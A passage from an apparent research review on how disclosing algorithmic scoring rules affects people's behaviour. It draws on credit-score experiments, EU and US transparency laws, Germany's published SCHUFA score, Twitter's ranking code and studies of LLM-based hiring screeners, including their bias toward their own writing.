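
The experiment could also overstate the problem, because the researchers preferred characteristics for which the standard and redesigned rules differed clearly. They acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that this tends to favour rules that are sensitive to gaming.

Other features of the design limited gaming. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so people had little time to practise or share tips, and a reward of a few cents gave them little reason to try. Real borrowers may need a loan to pay rent, can follow the same score for years, and can read the many websites about "hacking" a credit score. If that advice is good, people could game a real published rule much more than they did in Nairobi.

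In the final stage, a power outage and a flaw in the app stopped many people from uploading their data in the first two weeks, and the researchers dropped one later week because the server had lost several days of records. Some of the redesigned rules contained a calculation error. The researchers estimate that the median rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement the corrected version would have, so the error probably did not affect the comparison much.

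Retraining would not have been an easy substitute for the redesign. In simulations that used the measured costs, a lender that kept refitting a standard rule to people's latest behaviour nearly matched the redesigned rule after about four rounds. Its performance then got worse, and for intelligence it eventually fell below its starting level.

### Telling borrowers their own score

Borrowers in the United States know more about their scores than the Kenyan participants did. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret but publishes five groups of factors with approximate weights. Payment history counts for about 35% and the amount owed for about 30%, while the length of the credit history, new credit and the mix of credit types make up the rest.

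Folk theories persist despite this guidance. Some cardholders wrongly believe that carrying a balance from month to month helps their score. Paying interest does not raise the score, and a high balance relative to the card's limit lowers it. Like the freelancer who trusted a forum's wrong weights, these borrowers act on a mistaken theory, but they also pay interest as a result. Others avoid looking up their own score because they think checking it does harm. The only kind of check that can lower the score is a lender's check after an application, so this fear has a small chilling effect, keeping people from information that would help them.

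Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested what happens when borrowers see their own FICO score. The experiment covered more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender, which sent a randomly chosen group regular emails saying that their score was available to view. A year later, this group was less likely to have overdue accounts than customers who had received no emails. The emailed group's average score was also higher, but by less than one point on a scale from 300 to 850.

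The emails also made people's beliefs about their credit scores more accurate. In a follow-up survey, recipients were less likely to overestimate their score. This suggests one way the emails could have worked, because people who wrongly think their credit is good have less reason to worry about a late payment. But an email from a lender also reminds people that they have a loan, which may explain part of the result. A comparison group sent equally frequent emails that didn't mention a score would help separate the two effects.

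A gain of less than one point wouldn't change many lending decisions. But it is an average over everyone who received the emails, including people who never looked at their score, so the effect on those who looked was probably larger. Some borrowers also had little room to respond. Learning their score can help people who simply forget to pay on time, but not people who pay late because they have run out of money.

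Unlike the phone challenges in Nairobi, the FICO emails encouraged behaviour that lenders value in itself. Someone who starts paying on time to raise their score is still a more reliable payer. Whether a response counts as gaming or improvement therefore depends partly on what the scorer measures. Publishing a rule encourages people to do what it rewards, whether that is repaying debts or making calls and sending texts.

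### When the disclosed score is wrong

Accurate scores can correct people's beliefs about themselves, but people may also believe a wrong score. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, gave participants fundamentally wrong scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Participants' behaviour moved towards the scores, so the false predictions partly came true.

In the earlier example of performative prediction, the bank's higher interest rate makes default more likely. Here the score influenced people simply because they had seen it.

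Bauer and Gill suggest two reasons for the effect. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The other is "moral wiggle room", the use of an ambiguous situation as an excuse to act selfishly. A borrower whom a lender already considers unreliable might feel less obliged to repay. Part of the effect appeared only when the score came from an algorithm, not a human expert. The researchers attribute this to how participants interpreted other people's reasons for overriding each kind of score.

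In Naito and Shirado's box experiment, people gave up a guaranteed dollar because of an AI prediction they had not seen. Bauer and Gill's participants knew their scores, which suggests that telling people their score doesn't necessarily free them from its influence. That influence also makes errors harder to find. If people who receive a wrongly low score then behave worse, the lender's records will make the score look accurate.

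The FICO result is more hopeful, since many borrowers had overestimated their scores and paid more reliably after learning the true ones. One difference is that borrowers can act on a FICO score, because its factors are published and paying on time raises it. Someone who receives only a verdict on their character has no similar way to change it and may find it easier to accept. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of score directly.

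### What each level of disclosure changed

The experiments cover three of the four levels of disclosure. The hidden group in Kenya knew that a scorer was in use and slightly more, because the app also showed them which characteristic was being scored.

| What people learn | Accuracy of belief | Gaming | Improvement | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a scorer is in use | Guesses mostly pointed the wrong way in Kenya | People tried, but mostly missed | Not tested | People facing an AI judge presented themselves as more analytical |
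| Which factors count | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| The full rule | Responses mostly pointed the right way in Kenya | More accurate, and the scorer's error rose | Impossible in the Kenyan design | People could follow the rule instead of guessing |
| Their own score | FICO emails reduced overestimation | Unclear | Slightly fewer late payments | People moved towards wrong scores |

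The missing second level matters most for policy, because many companies already publish a list of factors. The Kenyan experiment compared no information about the rule with the complete formula, so its results can't separate the benefit to participants of knowing each factor's direction from the benefit of knowing its size. The earlier freelancer example suggests that most of the benefit comes from knowing the direction. A person who knows only that calls help and texts hurt would avoid the common mistake in Nairobi, but would not know that an extra call earns less than a cent. They might therefore game more than someone who has seen the whole rule.

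Researchers could test this by adding a third group to the Kenyan design that sees the factors and their directions but not the weights. A real lender could also show randomly chosen customers one of two lists, either habits that help people repay or habits that are only correlated with repayment. If borrowers respond equally to both, the first list should reduce defaults, while the second should only make the score less accurate.

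## Transparency laws and what followed them

Several laws require scorers to list the factors that count, a level of disclosure the experiments did not test. Other laws require reasons for a person's own result, or only a notice that a system is in use. None of the laws in the table requires a scorer to publish its full rule.

| Law | Who receives the information | What they should learn | Status in December 2026 |
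|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Workers and others subject to a high-risk system | That the system is in use | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who believe a decision harmed them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since August 2026, with unclear reach |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People subject to automated decisions | How their own data led to the result | In force |
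| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | The main factors, their relative importance and reasons for sanctions | National deadline passed on 2 December 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms | The main factors behind recommendations, and reasons for restricting a post | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Borrowers whom a lender refuses | The main reasons | In force |
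| New York City's Local Law 144 | Job candidates and employees seeking promotion | That a tool is in use and which qualities it assesses | In force, weakly enforced |

### Whom the AI Act informs

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, managing workers and judging creditworthiness. Article 13, on transparency, requires the makers of these systems to give information to deployers, the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what deployers must receive, such as instructions, accuracy figures and known risks. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool receives this information, but the applicants do not.

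Two other articles cover the people a system scores. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Organisations that use such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people they are doing so. This is the lowest level of disclosure, because the notice need not say what the system looks for. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

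In July 2026 the European Union postponed the notice requirement through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The duties for high-risk systems in hiring, work and credit now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, given in the consolidated *Article 113*. People therefore gained the right to ask for an explanation 16 months before the notice becomes mandatory.

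An exemption for older systems weakens both articles. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was in service before the start date in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could start using a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and owe applicants no notice until the tool is significantly redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Read literally, the exemption also means that Article 86 applies to nothing for now, because every system in use today was in service before the start date, though a court might not read it so literally.

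### Reasons for a person's own result

Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Unlike Article 86, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without real human involvement. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that credit bureaus fall outside these rules because they only supply a score and the lender decides. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), explains that a score now counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The same reasoning could help a job applicant whose recruiter simply follows an AI ranking.

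A second case settled what a company must tell the person it scores. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must describe what it actually did, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. It added that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, so publishing the full rule would not satisfy a person's right to reasons under EU law.

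Explanations of this kind can still reveal much of the scoring rule. The earlier marketplace gives quick replies a weight of 3 and bids a weight of −1. If it tells one rejected freelancer that two more quick replies would have added 6 points, and another that four fewer bids would have added 4, it has disclosed both weights. Rejected people who pool their explanations could rebuild any score that is a simple sum. A score would be harder to rebuild if the effect of one factor depended on the others.

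If a company objects that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

Drivers have used the same right against ride-hailing companies. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with drivers who had asked Uber and its competitor Ola how automated systems had scored or dismissed them. The court rejected the companies' trade-secret defence and found that the human review in Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic. The ruling came after nearly three years of litigation, and later that year a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it still had not complied fully. Few couriers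 who wonder why they have stopped getting orders could pursue such a long case.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for companies to give explanations without waiting for a request. If only the few people who ask receive reasons, everyone else keeps relying on folk theories and may hear those reasons only as rumour. BEUC also asks for official guidelines on how Article 86 fits with the GDPR, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation.

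American borrowers don't have to ask so persistently. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give the specific main reasons for its decision, and the official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. A notice might say that an applicant's card balances were too high, but it doesn't have to say how much lower they should have been, which is the information the European court had in mind.

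The closest experimental evidence comes from the Sallie Mae emails, which told borrowers their FICO score and slightly reduced late payments. But those emails went to existing customers. Someone who has just been turned down for credit may pay more attention to the reasons, or may have less money to act on them.

### Factors for platform workers and creators

The Platform Work Directive is the most demanding of these laws for gig workers. Platforms must tell workers the main factors their automated systems consider, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's behaviour influences decisions. A platform that suspends an account must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Workers can also ask for a human review and expect a reply within two weeks.

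The Directive also covers rule changes, which publishing a rule once doesn't address. Platforms must inform workers before introducing changes that affect working conditions or the monitoring of work. This would have given advance warning to freelancers on the platform Rahman studied, who saw their scores move without knowing whether the formula had changed. Workers could also take their ratings and reviews to another platform, which would reduce the dependence that made some freelancers so cautious.

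EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article about Germany's implementation, gives the EU's estimate that more than 28 million people work through such platforms. Progress was uneven. In April, Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) was still tracking which countries had acted, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported before the deadline that Hungary had not yet taken any steps. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* also stresses that the form of the national rules is uncertain.

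Where a country is late to pass the Directive into law, workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform, so it is too early to study how the Directive affects workers' behaviour. The staggered start could let researchers compare couriers for the same company in countries that passed the law on time and countries that did not. Researchers would have to record what couriers believe and which orders they refuse before the late countries catch up.

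The main law for creators is the Digital Services Act. Online platforms, except small ones, must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. These disclosures are meant to explain to viewers why a platform suggests something to them. Creators can read them too, but a video maker learns little about what to make from a statement that the platform considers "what you have watched before". The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Viewers choose between the feeds, so a creator may have to make videos that do well in both.

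The Act's rule on restrictions applies more directly to shadowbanning. A platform that demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms must tell the author and explain why. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X, formerly Twitter, had breached both this Act and the GDPR by reducing the reach of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without a proper explanation. But a platform doesn't have to explain an ordinary low ranking. A creator who receives no explanation therefore can't tell whether the platform left the post alone or restricted it illegally, and may still suspect a hidden penalty.

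### New York's notices

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish a summary of the audit. They must also notify candidates and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Researchers and auditors have checked whether employers comply.

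The law thus combines the first two levels of disclosure. On paper, applicants in New York should know more than the participants in the AI-judge experiments, who usually learned only who would judge them. The city's rules require employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative, but employers may refuse to offer one. The law firm briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) incorrectly describes the notice as informing candidates of a right to opt out.

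Few applicants seem to receive the notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices. The study could not establish how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives an AI score the same weight as an interview and a reference can conclude that it doesn't have to notify applicants.

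Applicants therefore learn very little from the absence of a notice. Suppose that half of all employers use an AI tool and that only one in ten of those posts a notice. Without a notice, the chance that an employer uses one is still 47% (0.45 out of 0.95), barely below the initial 50%. If 95% of them posted notices, the chance would fall to about 5%. A notice law can reassure applicants whom AI doesn't assess only if most employers that use AI comply.

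Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Courts and regulators in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The high ratios may mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them.

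Enforcement has been weak, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

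The law has produced few notices for researchers of behaviour to study, so Goergen and colleagues and Avery and colleagues had to write their own. Even a full set of notices might mislead applicants, because the factor a notice names is not always what the tool measures. In an article on the New York law, Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and received 6 out of 9 for English. A notice that listed "English competency" would have met the disclosure requirement but misinformed candidates about the tool.

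### A credit bureau publishes its rule

SCHUFA has gone further than these laws require. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* explains that SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 to replace one built from 250 criteria. SCHUFA says the new score uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that people can add up themselves, with totals from 100 to 999. Borrowers and companies see the same number. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, so the new score is a rare large-scale case of the third level of disclosure.

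Complaints continued after the change. vzbv analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Many had seen their rating fall when the new system arrived, though their finances had not changed, and could not find out why. The published points show how the new score is calculated, but comparing it with the old one would require the old formula, which was secret. One man wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had received no answer by early May. Another learned that he could correct the recorded age of his address only by paying for an official certificate.

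Other complaints were possible only because people could now see the criteria. The score depends partly on how long someone has lived at their address, and one person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another objected that rewarding an old credit card favours people who live on credit. A 22-year-old complained that the system treated the ordinary facts of being young as risks. Transparency did not make these people trust the score, but they understood the criteria and could argue against them instead of guessing at them.

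Some misunderstandings remained after publication. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. He seems to have assumed that the score measured wealth, but it estimates the risk of non-payment from SCHUFA's records, which do not include savings.

Some people told advisers that they felt forced to consider the score before changing providers or signing contracts. Someone who could save €90 a year by changing banks might stay put to protect the age of their oldest account. This fits the definition of anticipatory conformity, and it comes close to a chilling effect because switching banks is lawful and sensible. It happens even though the rule is published, and a visible rule can make people conform more precisely than they could by guessing. However, people can now look up how many points they would lose by making a change, and ignore the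 score when the loss is very small.

Lenders can publish criteria such as a 15-year-old credit card or a long stay at one address without inviting much gaming, because these are hard to fake quickly, but an honest 22-year-old can't quickly meet them either. The redesigned Kenyan rules also gave more weight to behaviours that were harder to change. If transparency mandates lead scorers to use features that people can't alter, the mandates could reduce both gaming and real improvement.

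vzbv's cases can't show how common any of these reactions are, because advisers recorded particularly striking ones and people without complaints had no reason to call. SCHUFA's own records could show more. If the published rule discourages switching, people who would lose many points by changing banks should have switched less often after March 2026, compared with people who would lose few. German law also changed later in the year. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which sets out requirements for the transparency of scoring and the data it may use, applies from November 2026, so a study would be cleaner if it used only the months before then.

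### When a platform publishes its ranking code

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The release included the weights its main ranking model used for possible reactions, such as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Creators who read the list could easily conclude that one reply was worth 27 likes.

That reading is mistaken because the model multiplied each weight by the estimated probability that a given viewer would react that way, not by the number of likes and replies a post already had. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying. The like adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.0675, so their contributions are similar. A one in 5,000 chance that the viewer reports the post subtracts 0.0738, more than either the like or the reply adds. A creator who provoked arguments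 to get replies could therefore lose reach if a few more viewers were likely to report the post.

The company did not release the trained model that estimated the probabilities, so outsiders could not calculate a post's score. In January 2026 X published code for a replacement built around a version of Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. This model learns what to show from each user's past behaviour, without hand-written features. Engineers can learn a lot about the system's structure from such a release, but creators will find even less in it that they could use as a rule.

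Researchers can't tell from the code whether creators changed what they posted. They could count posts that ask for replies before and after March 2023, and compare them with the same people's posts on other platforms. But a rise in such posts could have several causes, since Twitter had recently changed owners and was about to give paying accounts more prominence. The posts also became harder to collect, as Twitter was closing the free data access that academics had relied on. The January 2026 release poses a different problem, because creators could adapt to the new code only if they had some idea of what it rewards.

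### Is gaming a good reason for secrecy?

Companies and governments have resisted disclosure mostly by arguing that it would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect examples. An FBI official told a court that discussing its phone-tracking devices would help suspects develop countermeasures. Computer scientists have argued that tax authorities must partly hide how they choose whom to audit. Even Reddit, whose ranking code was public, kept secret the part that disguises vote counts to frustrate spam accounts.

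Unlike most people scored by opaque algorithms, tax cheats, suspects and spammers want something that the rule exists to prevent, and one success can do serious harm. A freelancer who learns that quick replies count may reply faster. But some lenders and platforms also face determined cheats, like the Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards, so the argument can't be dismissed outside law enforcement.

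Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, reply that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under narrow conditions. Every algorithm relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. Their example is a system that helps a parole board decide whom to release. The board wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but the system predicts who will be arrested again, using features such as past arrests, employment and behaviour in prison. Those features come from records that may contain errors.

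The worry about gaming applies mainly to one of these steps, combining the features into a prediction. Disclosing that the system predicts rearrest doesn't show prisoners how to lower the prediction, but it lets the public ask whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violent crime. Showing prisoners their own records is also usually safe, since they can't edit the database, and it may expose mistakes.

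Even there, Cofone and Strandburg argue, gaming works only under several conditions. The proxy must be loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the feature without too much expense or effort. They must also understand a formula that may combine many features in complicated ways, and change enough of those features together. If the changes people make lead them to deserve the better outcome, or correct the algorithm's mistake, society gains. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the debate should focus on what to disclose, and that general warnings about gaming don't settle that.

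Their strongest counter-example is a proxy that is accurate only while nobody knows about it. If police learn that a gang meets at a certain place, being there is good evidence of involvement until the gang finds out that they know and moves. They also accept that algorithms lack a safeguard that people have. An interviewer who notices that everyone has started wearing a suit can stop being impressed by suits, while a model keeps giving them the same credit until someone modifies it.

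The Kenyan experiment supports part of their case. Participants who knew only which characteristic the app was looking for mostly failed to raise their scores, so disclosing that characteristic was safe for the scorer but not particularly helpful to the participants. Disclosing the whole formula made the score less accurate, but by much less than the researchers had expected.

Their argument from complexity is weaker. People don't need to understand a formula if someone tells them which change would alter the result, as the Court of Justice recommended in the Dun & Bradstreet case and as the Kenyan sliders did. The more an explanation helps an honest applicant, the less complexity protects the scorer. Complexity also hinders honest people who want to improve, because they face the same formula as the cheats.

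Cofone and Strandburg also point out that decision-makers have their own interests. They can respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret or by spending money on better proxies. Secrecy is cheaper for them, but much of the harm falls on people who guess the rule wrong. A company that says it can't disclose its rule may therefore just prefer not to pay for a better one. Companies can also misjudge their own interests. In Wang and colleagues' hiring model, a firm could earn more by publishing its rule.

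Different scorers should disclose different things. A lender could tell everyone that it predicts missed payments, show each borrower their own record, and publish the factors that reflect real repayment habits. It could withhold the signals it uses to detect stolen identities, because honest borrowers gain nothing by trying to change them.

### What a bare notice is likely to do

From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will make the lowest level of disclosure a legal duty across the EU for new high-risk systems. The evidence suggests that this disclosure alone will change how applicants describe themselves, because people who expect an AI judge present themselves as more analytical even when they have learned nothing about what the AI measures. A notice that names no factors gives applicants a reason to form a theory of the scorer, or to act on one they already have, but no way to check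 it. A list of factors, or reasons for the decision, at least contains information that could contradict the theory.

Reasons given after a decision should also help different people than a list of factors published beforehand. Reasons are useful mainly to people who will face the same scorer again, such as couriers and borrowers. A job applicant who applies once to each employer would benefit more from the list of factors. The AI Act gives applicants a bare notice and an explanation afterwards, which by this reasoning are the two forms of disclosure least likely to help them before they apply.

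An employer could test this by randomly giving applicants one of two notices, the first saying only that an AI will assess them and the second also listing the qualities it assesses. Before the assessment, researchers would ask applicants what they think the AI rewards and compare their guesses with what it does reward, which the employer can measure by scoring sample answers. If the argument is right, applicants who see the first notice should guess no more accurately than people who see no notice, but should change how they present themselves more than those people do. Applicants who see the list should guess more accurately and emphasise the listed qualities. If their guesses were no more accurate than those of the first group, the case for factor lists would be much weaker.

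Such a trial would have to run somewhere that still allows a bare notice, which New York City does not for tools its law covers. It should also check whether the listed names match what the tool measures, since a misleading list could be worse than none, and record who drops out after seeing the notice. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, mentioning an AI judge lowered completion by only about 3 points, if at all, so a trial would need several thousand applicants to detect a difference of that size between two notices.

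## What the evidence predicts for more capable AI scorers

Most scorers studied so far apply a formula, such as a weighted sum of phone calls or an average of customer ratings. Employers are now also using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which can read a whole application and hold a conversation with the applicant. Research on LLM scorers is recent, and most of it tests how the models score documents, not how people respond to being scored by them. To predict how people will behave, we therefore have to combine this research with the older evidence.

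### Who uses capable scorers

Screening software was common before LLMs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. AI interviews are newer. *Chattbot gör jobbintervjun* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that companies once used chatbot interviews mainly for mass recruitment in retail and manufacturing, but that some American firms now use them for first interviews in office jobs below management level. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) says most human resources leaders would trust AI to interview applicants. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) links the growing use of AI interviews to a rise in applications written with AI.

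Job seekers would accept AI interviews, but only with human review and clear rules, according to data that Greenhouse, a recruitment software company, gathered from 2,832 of them (Human Resources Director, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation*, 2026). Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, describes people with jobs avoiding employers that use AI interviews. Freelancers who did not depend on a platform also looked elsewhere. The applicants who remain may therefore be those with the strongest reasons to conform.

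Most of the evidence on capable scorers comes from hiring. Outside hiring, the social network X ranks posts with a model built around a chatbot, and Almog and colleagues note that firms are starting to use AI for performance reviews. Germany's main credit score has instead moved to a simple published formula.

### Reading more than one signal

A scorer that uses many kinds of behaviour makes it less useful to fake any one of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming one measure raises that measure a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every measure by a smaller amount. For example, an applicant with a month to prepare might gain 10 points on one test by practising for it, or 3 points on each of five tests by learning the job, for a total of 15.

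| How employers judge | Gain from practising for one test | Gain from learning the job |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same single test | 10 | 3 |
| All use the average of five tests | 2 | 3 |
| Five employers each use a different test | 10 at one employer, nothing at the others | 3 at each employer |

Real improvement helps an applicant more than practising for a test only when the scorer combines the tests. If five employers use different tests and each requires 8 more points, the applicant does better to pick one employer and practise for its test. But combining tests loses this advantage if AI tools let the applicant fake everything at once. A chatbot that raised all five scores by 4 points, by writing a matching letter, portfolio and set of test answers, would help the applicant more than a month of learning.

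In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that polish affects scores less when evaluators have more information. They had 11 LLMs write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters was 0.12 points. The evaluators most rewarded letters that were similar to the job advert, but once they could see the CV, similarity to the CV counted equally, and a letter that merely echoed the advert gained less.

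Capable models still react to presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed résumés without changing the candidate's competence, and found that AI-polished prose and layout were among the changes that made LLM screening least stable. A single trick is less useful against a model that reads more, but the model may still attend to the wrong things.

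### When everyone can write well

A tailored application used to be evidence of ability because it took effort, and able workers found the effort easier. Economists call this a costly signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com matched the job posts. Before LLMs, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job.

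Galdin and Silbert then used data from before LLMs to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had to compare workers mainly on price. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers. These figures describe an extreme case, not what has happened on the site.

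Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after Freelancer.com gave subscribers on its higher plans a button that wrote tailored cover letters in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. Among the workers with access, 64.6% tried it, and the tool wrote 16.8% of all letters. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, so letters became less useful for telling applicants apart. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of their effort.

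Employers turned to the platform's reputation score, which is harder to generate and is calculated by a proprietary method. The link between this score and employers' replies rose by 22%. AI writing tools therefore make the opaque score more important for freelancers who already fear for their ratings. They also make entry harder for newcomers, who have no score. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the following months, whereas the simulation did. The two results are compatible because most letters were still written without the tool and the letters still carried some information.

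Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this will be a general pattern. They say that the harder a system exploits regularities in past data, the faster people adapt and make those regularities obsolete, and that more capable systems provoke sharper changes. Their examples include job candidates who rewrite their résumés for screening software. The speed of the change at Freelancer.com fits the argument, but a new tool for applicants caused that change, not a scorer that relied too heavily on letters. The evidence that capable scorers themselves speed up adaptation is still mostly theoretical.

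Suspicion of AI also affects people who are not using it. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. An applicant who hears this has a reason to write less smoothly, even though screening software may reward smooth prose, and can't tell whether a recruiter or the software will assess the application first.

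### Models that prefer their own writing

An applicant may use the same LLM as the employer. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before LLMs were common and had nine models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between the original summary and its own, without seeing the rest of the résumé. After adjusting for measurable differences in quality, the researchers found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This is the chance that a model picks its own version minus the chance that it picks the original, so 82% means that the model picked its own version about 91 times in 100.

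The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, but the models also tended to pick their own version when human readers preferred the original. In a simulation, the screening model chose four candidates to interview from five with original résumés and five with résumés it had rewritten. The rewritten résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. Applicants who believed that running a résumé through a chatbot helps would have been right about these models. The bias was similar when a model only polished the original.

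When the choice was between two AI-written versions, self-preference was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Newer models gave similar results in the cover-letter study. With the CV visible, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points out of 10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. In the worst pairing that Pagan and colleagues tested, strong candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop and weaker candidates used a leading one. About two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place because of this difference. Adding letters displaced about two others even when everyone used the same writing model. The candidates had not chosen these jobs, so real letters might differ more in substance.

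These results suggest that self-preference mainly penalises applicants who write without AI and, to a lesser extent, those who use a weak tool. If nearly all applicants use a strong model, the advantage mostly cancels out, as it does when everyone can game a score equally well. Until then, applicants who prefer to write for themselves are under pressure to use AI instead.

Employers can reduce the bias. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, its self-preference fell from 82% to 61%. When two small models with little bias voted alongside it, the figure fell to 30%.

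### A judge that seems to know you

Some people gave up a guaranteed dollar in Naito and Shirado's box experiment because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. More capable scorers will give people better reason to trust such predictions, which could do good or harm. An applicant who thinks an AI interviewer will detect exaggeration may exaggerate less, which would help honest applicants and the employer. Another may assume the system will rate them unsuitable and never apply. An employer could test this by telling a random half of potential applicants how often its system's past predictions had been right. If the system is less accurate than people assume, more of those who doubt their chances should apply once they are told.

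### One model, many employers

People rejected by one employer usually hope that the next will judge them differently. Bommasani and colleagues tested how far shared software removes that second chance. They analysed 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games and reused the results if they applied elsewhere within 330 days. Its models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider.

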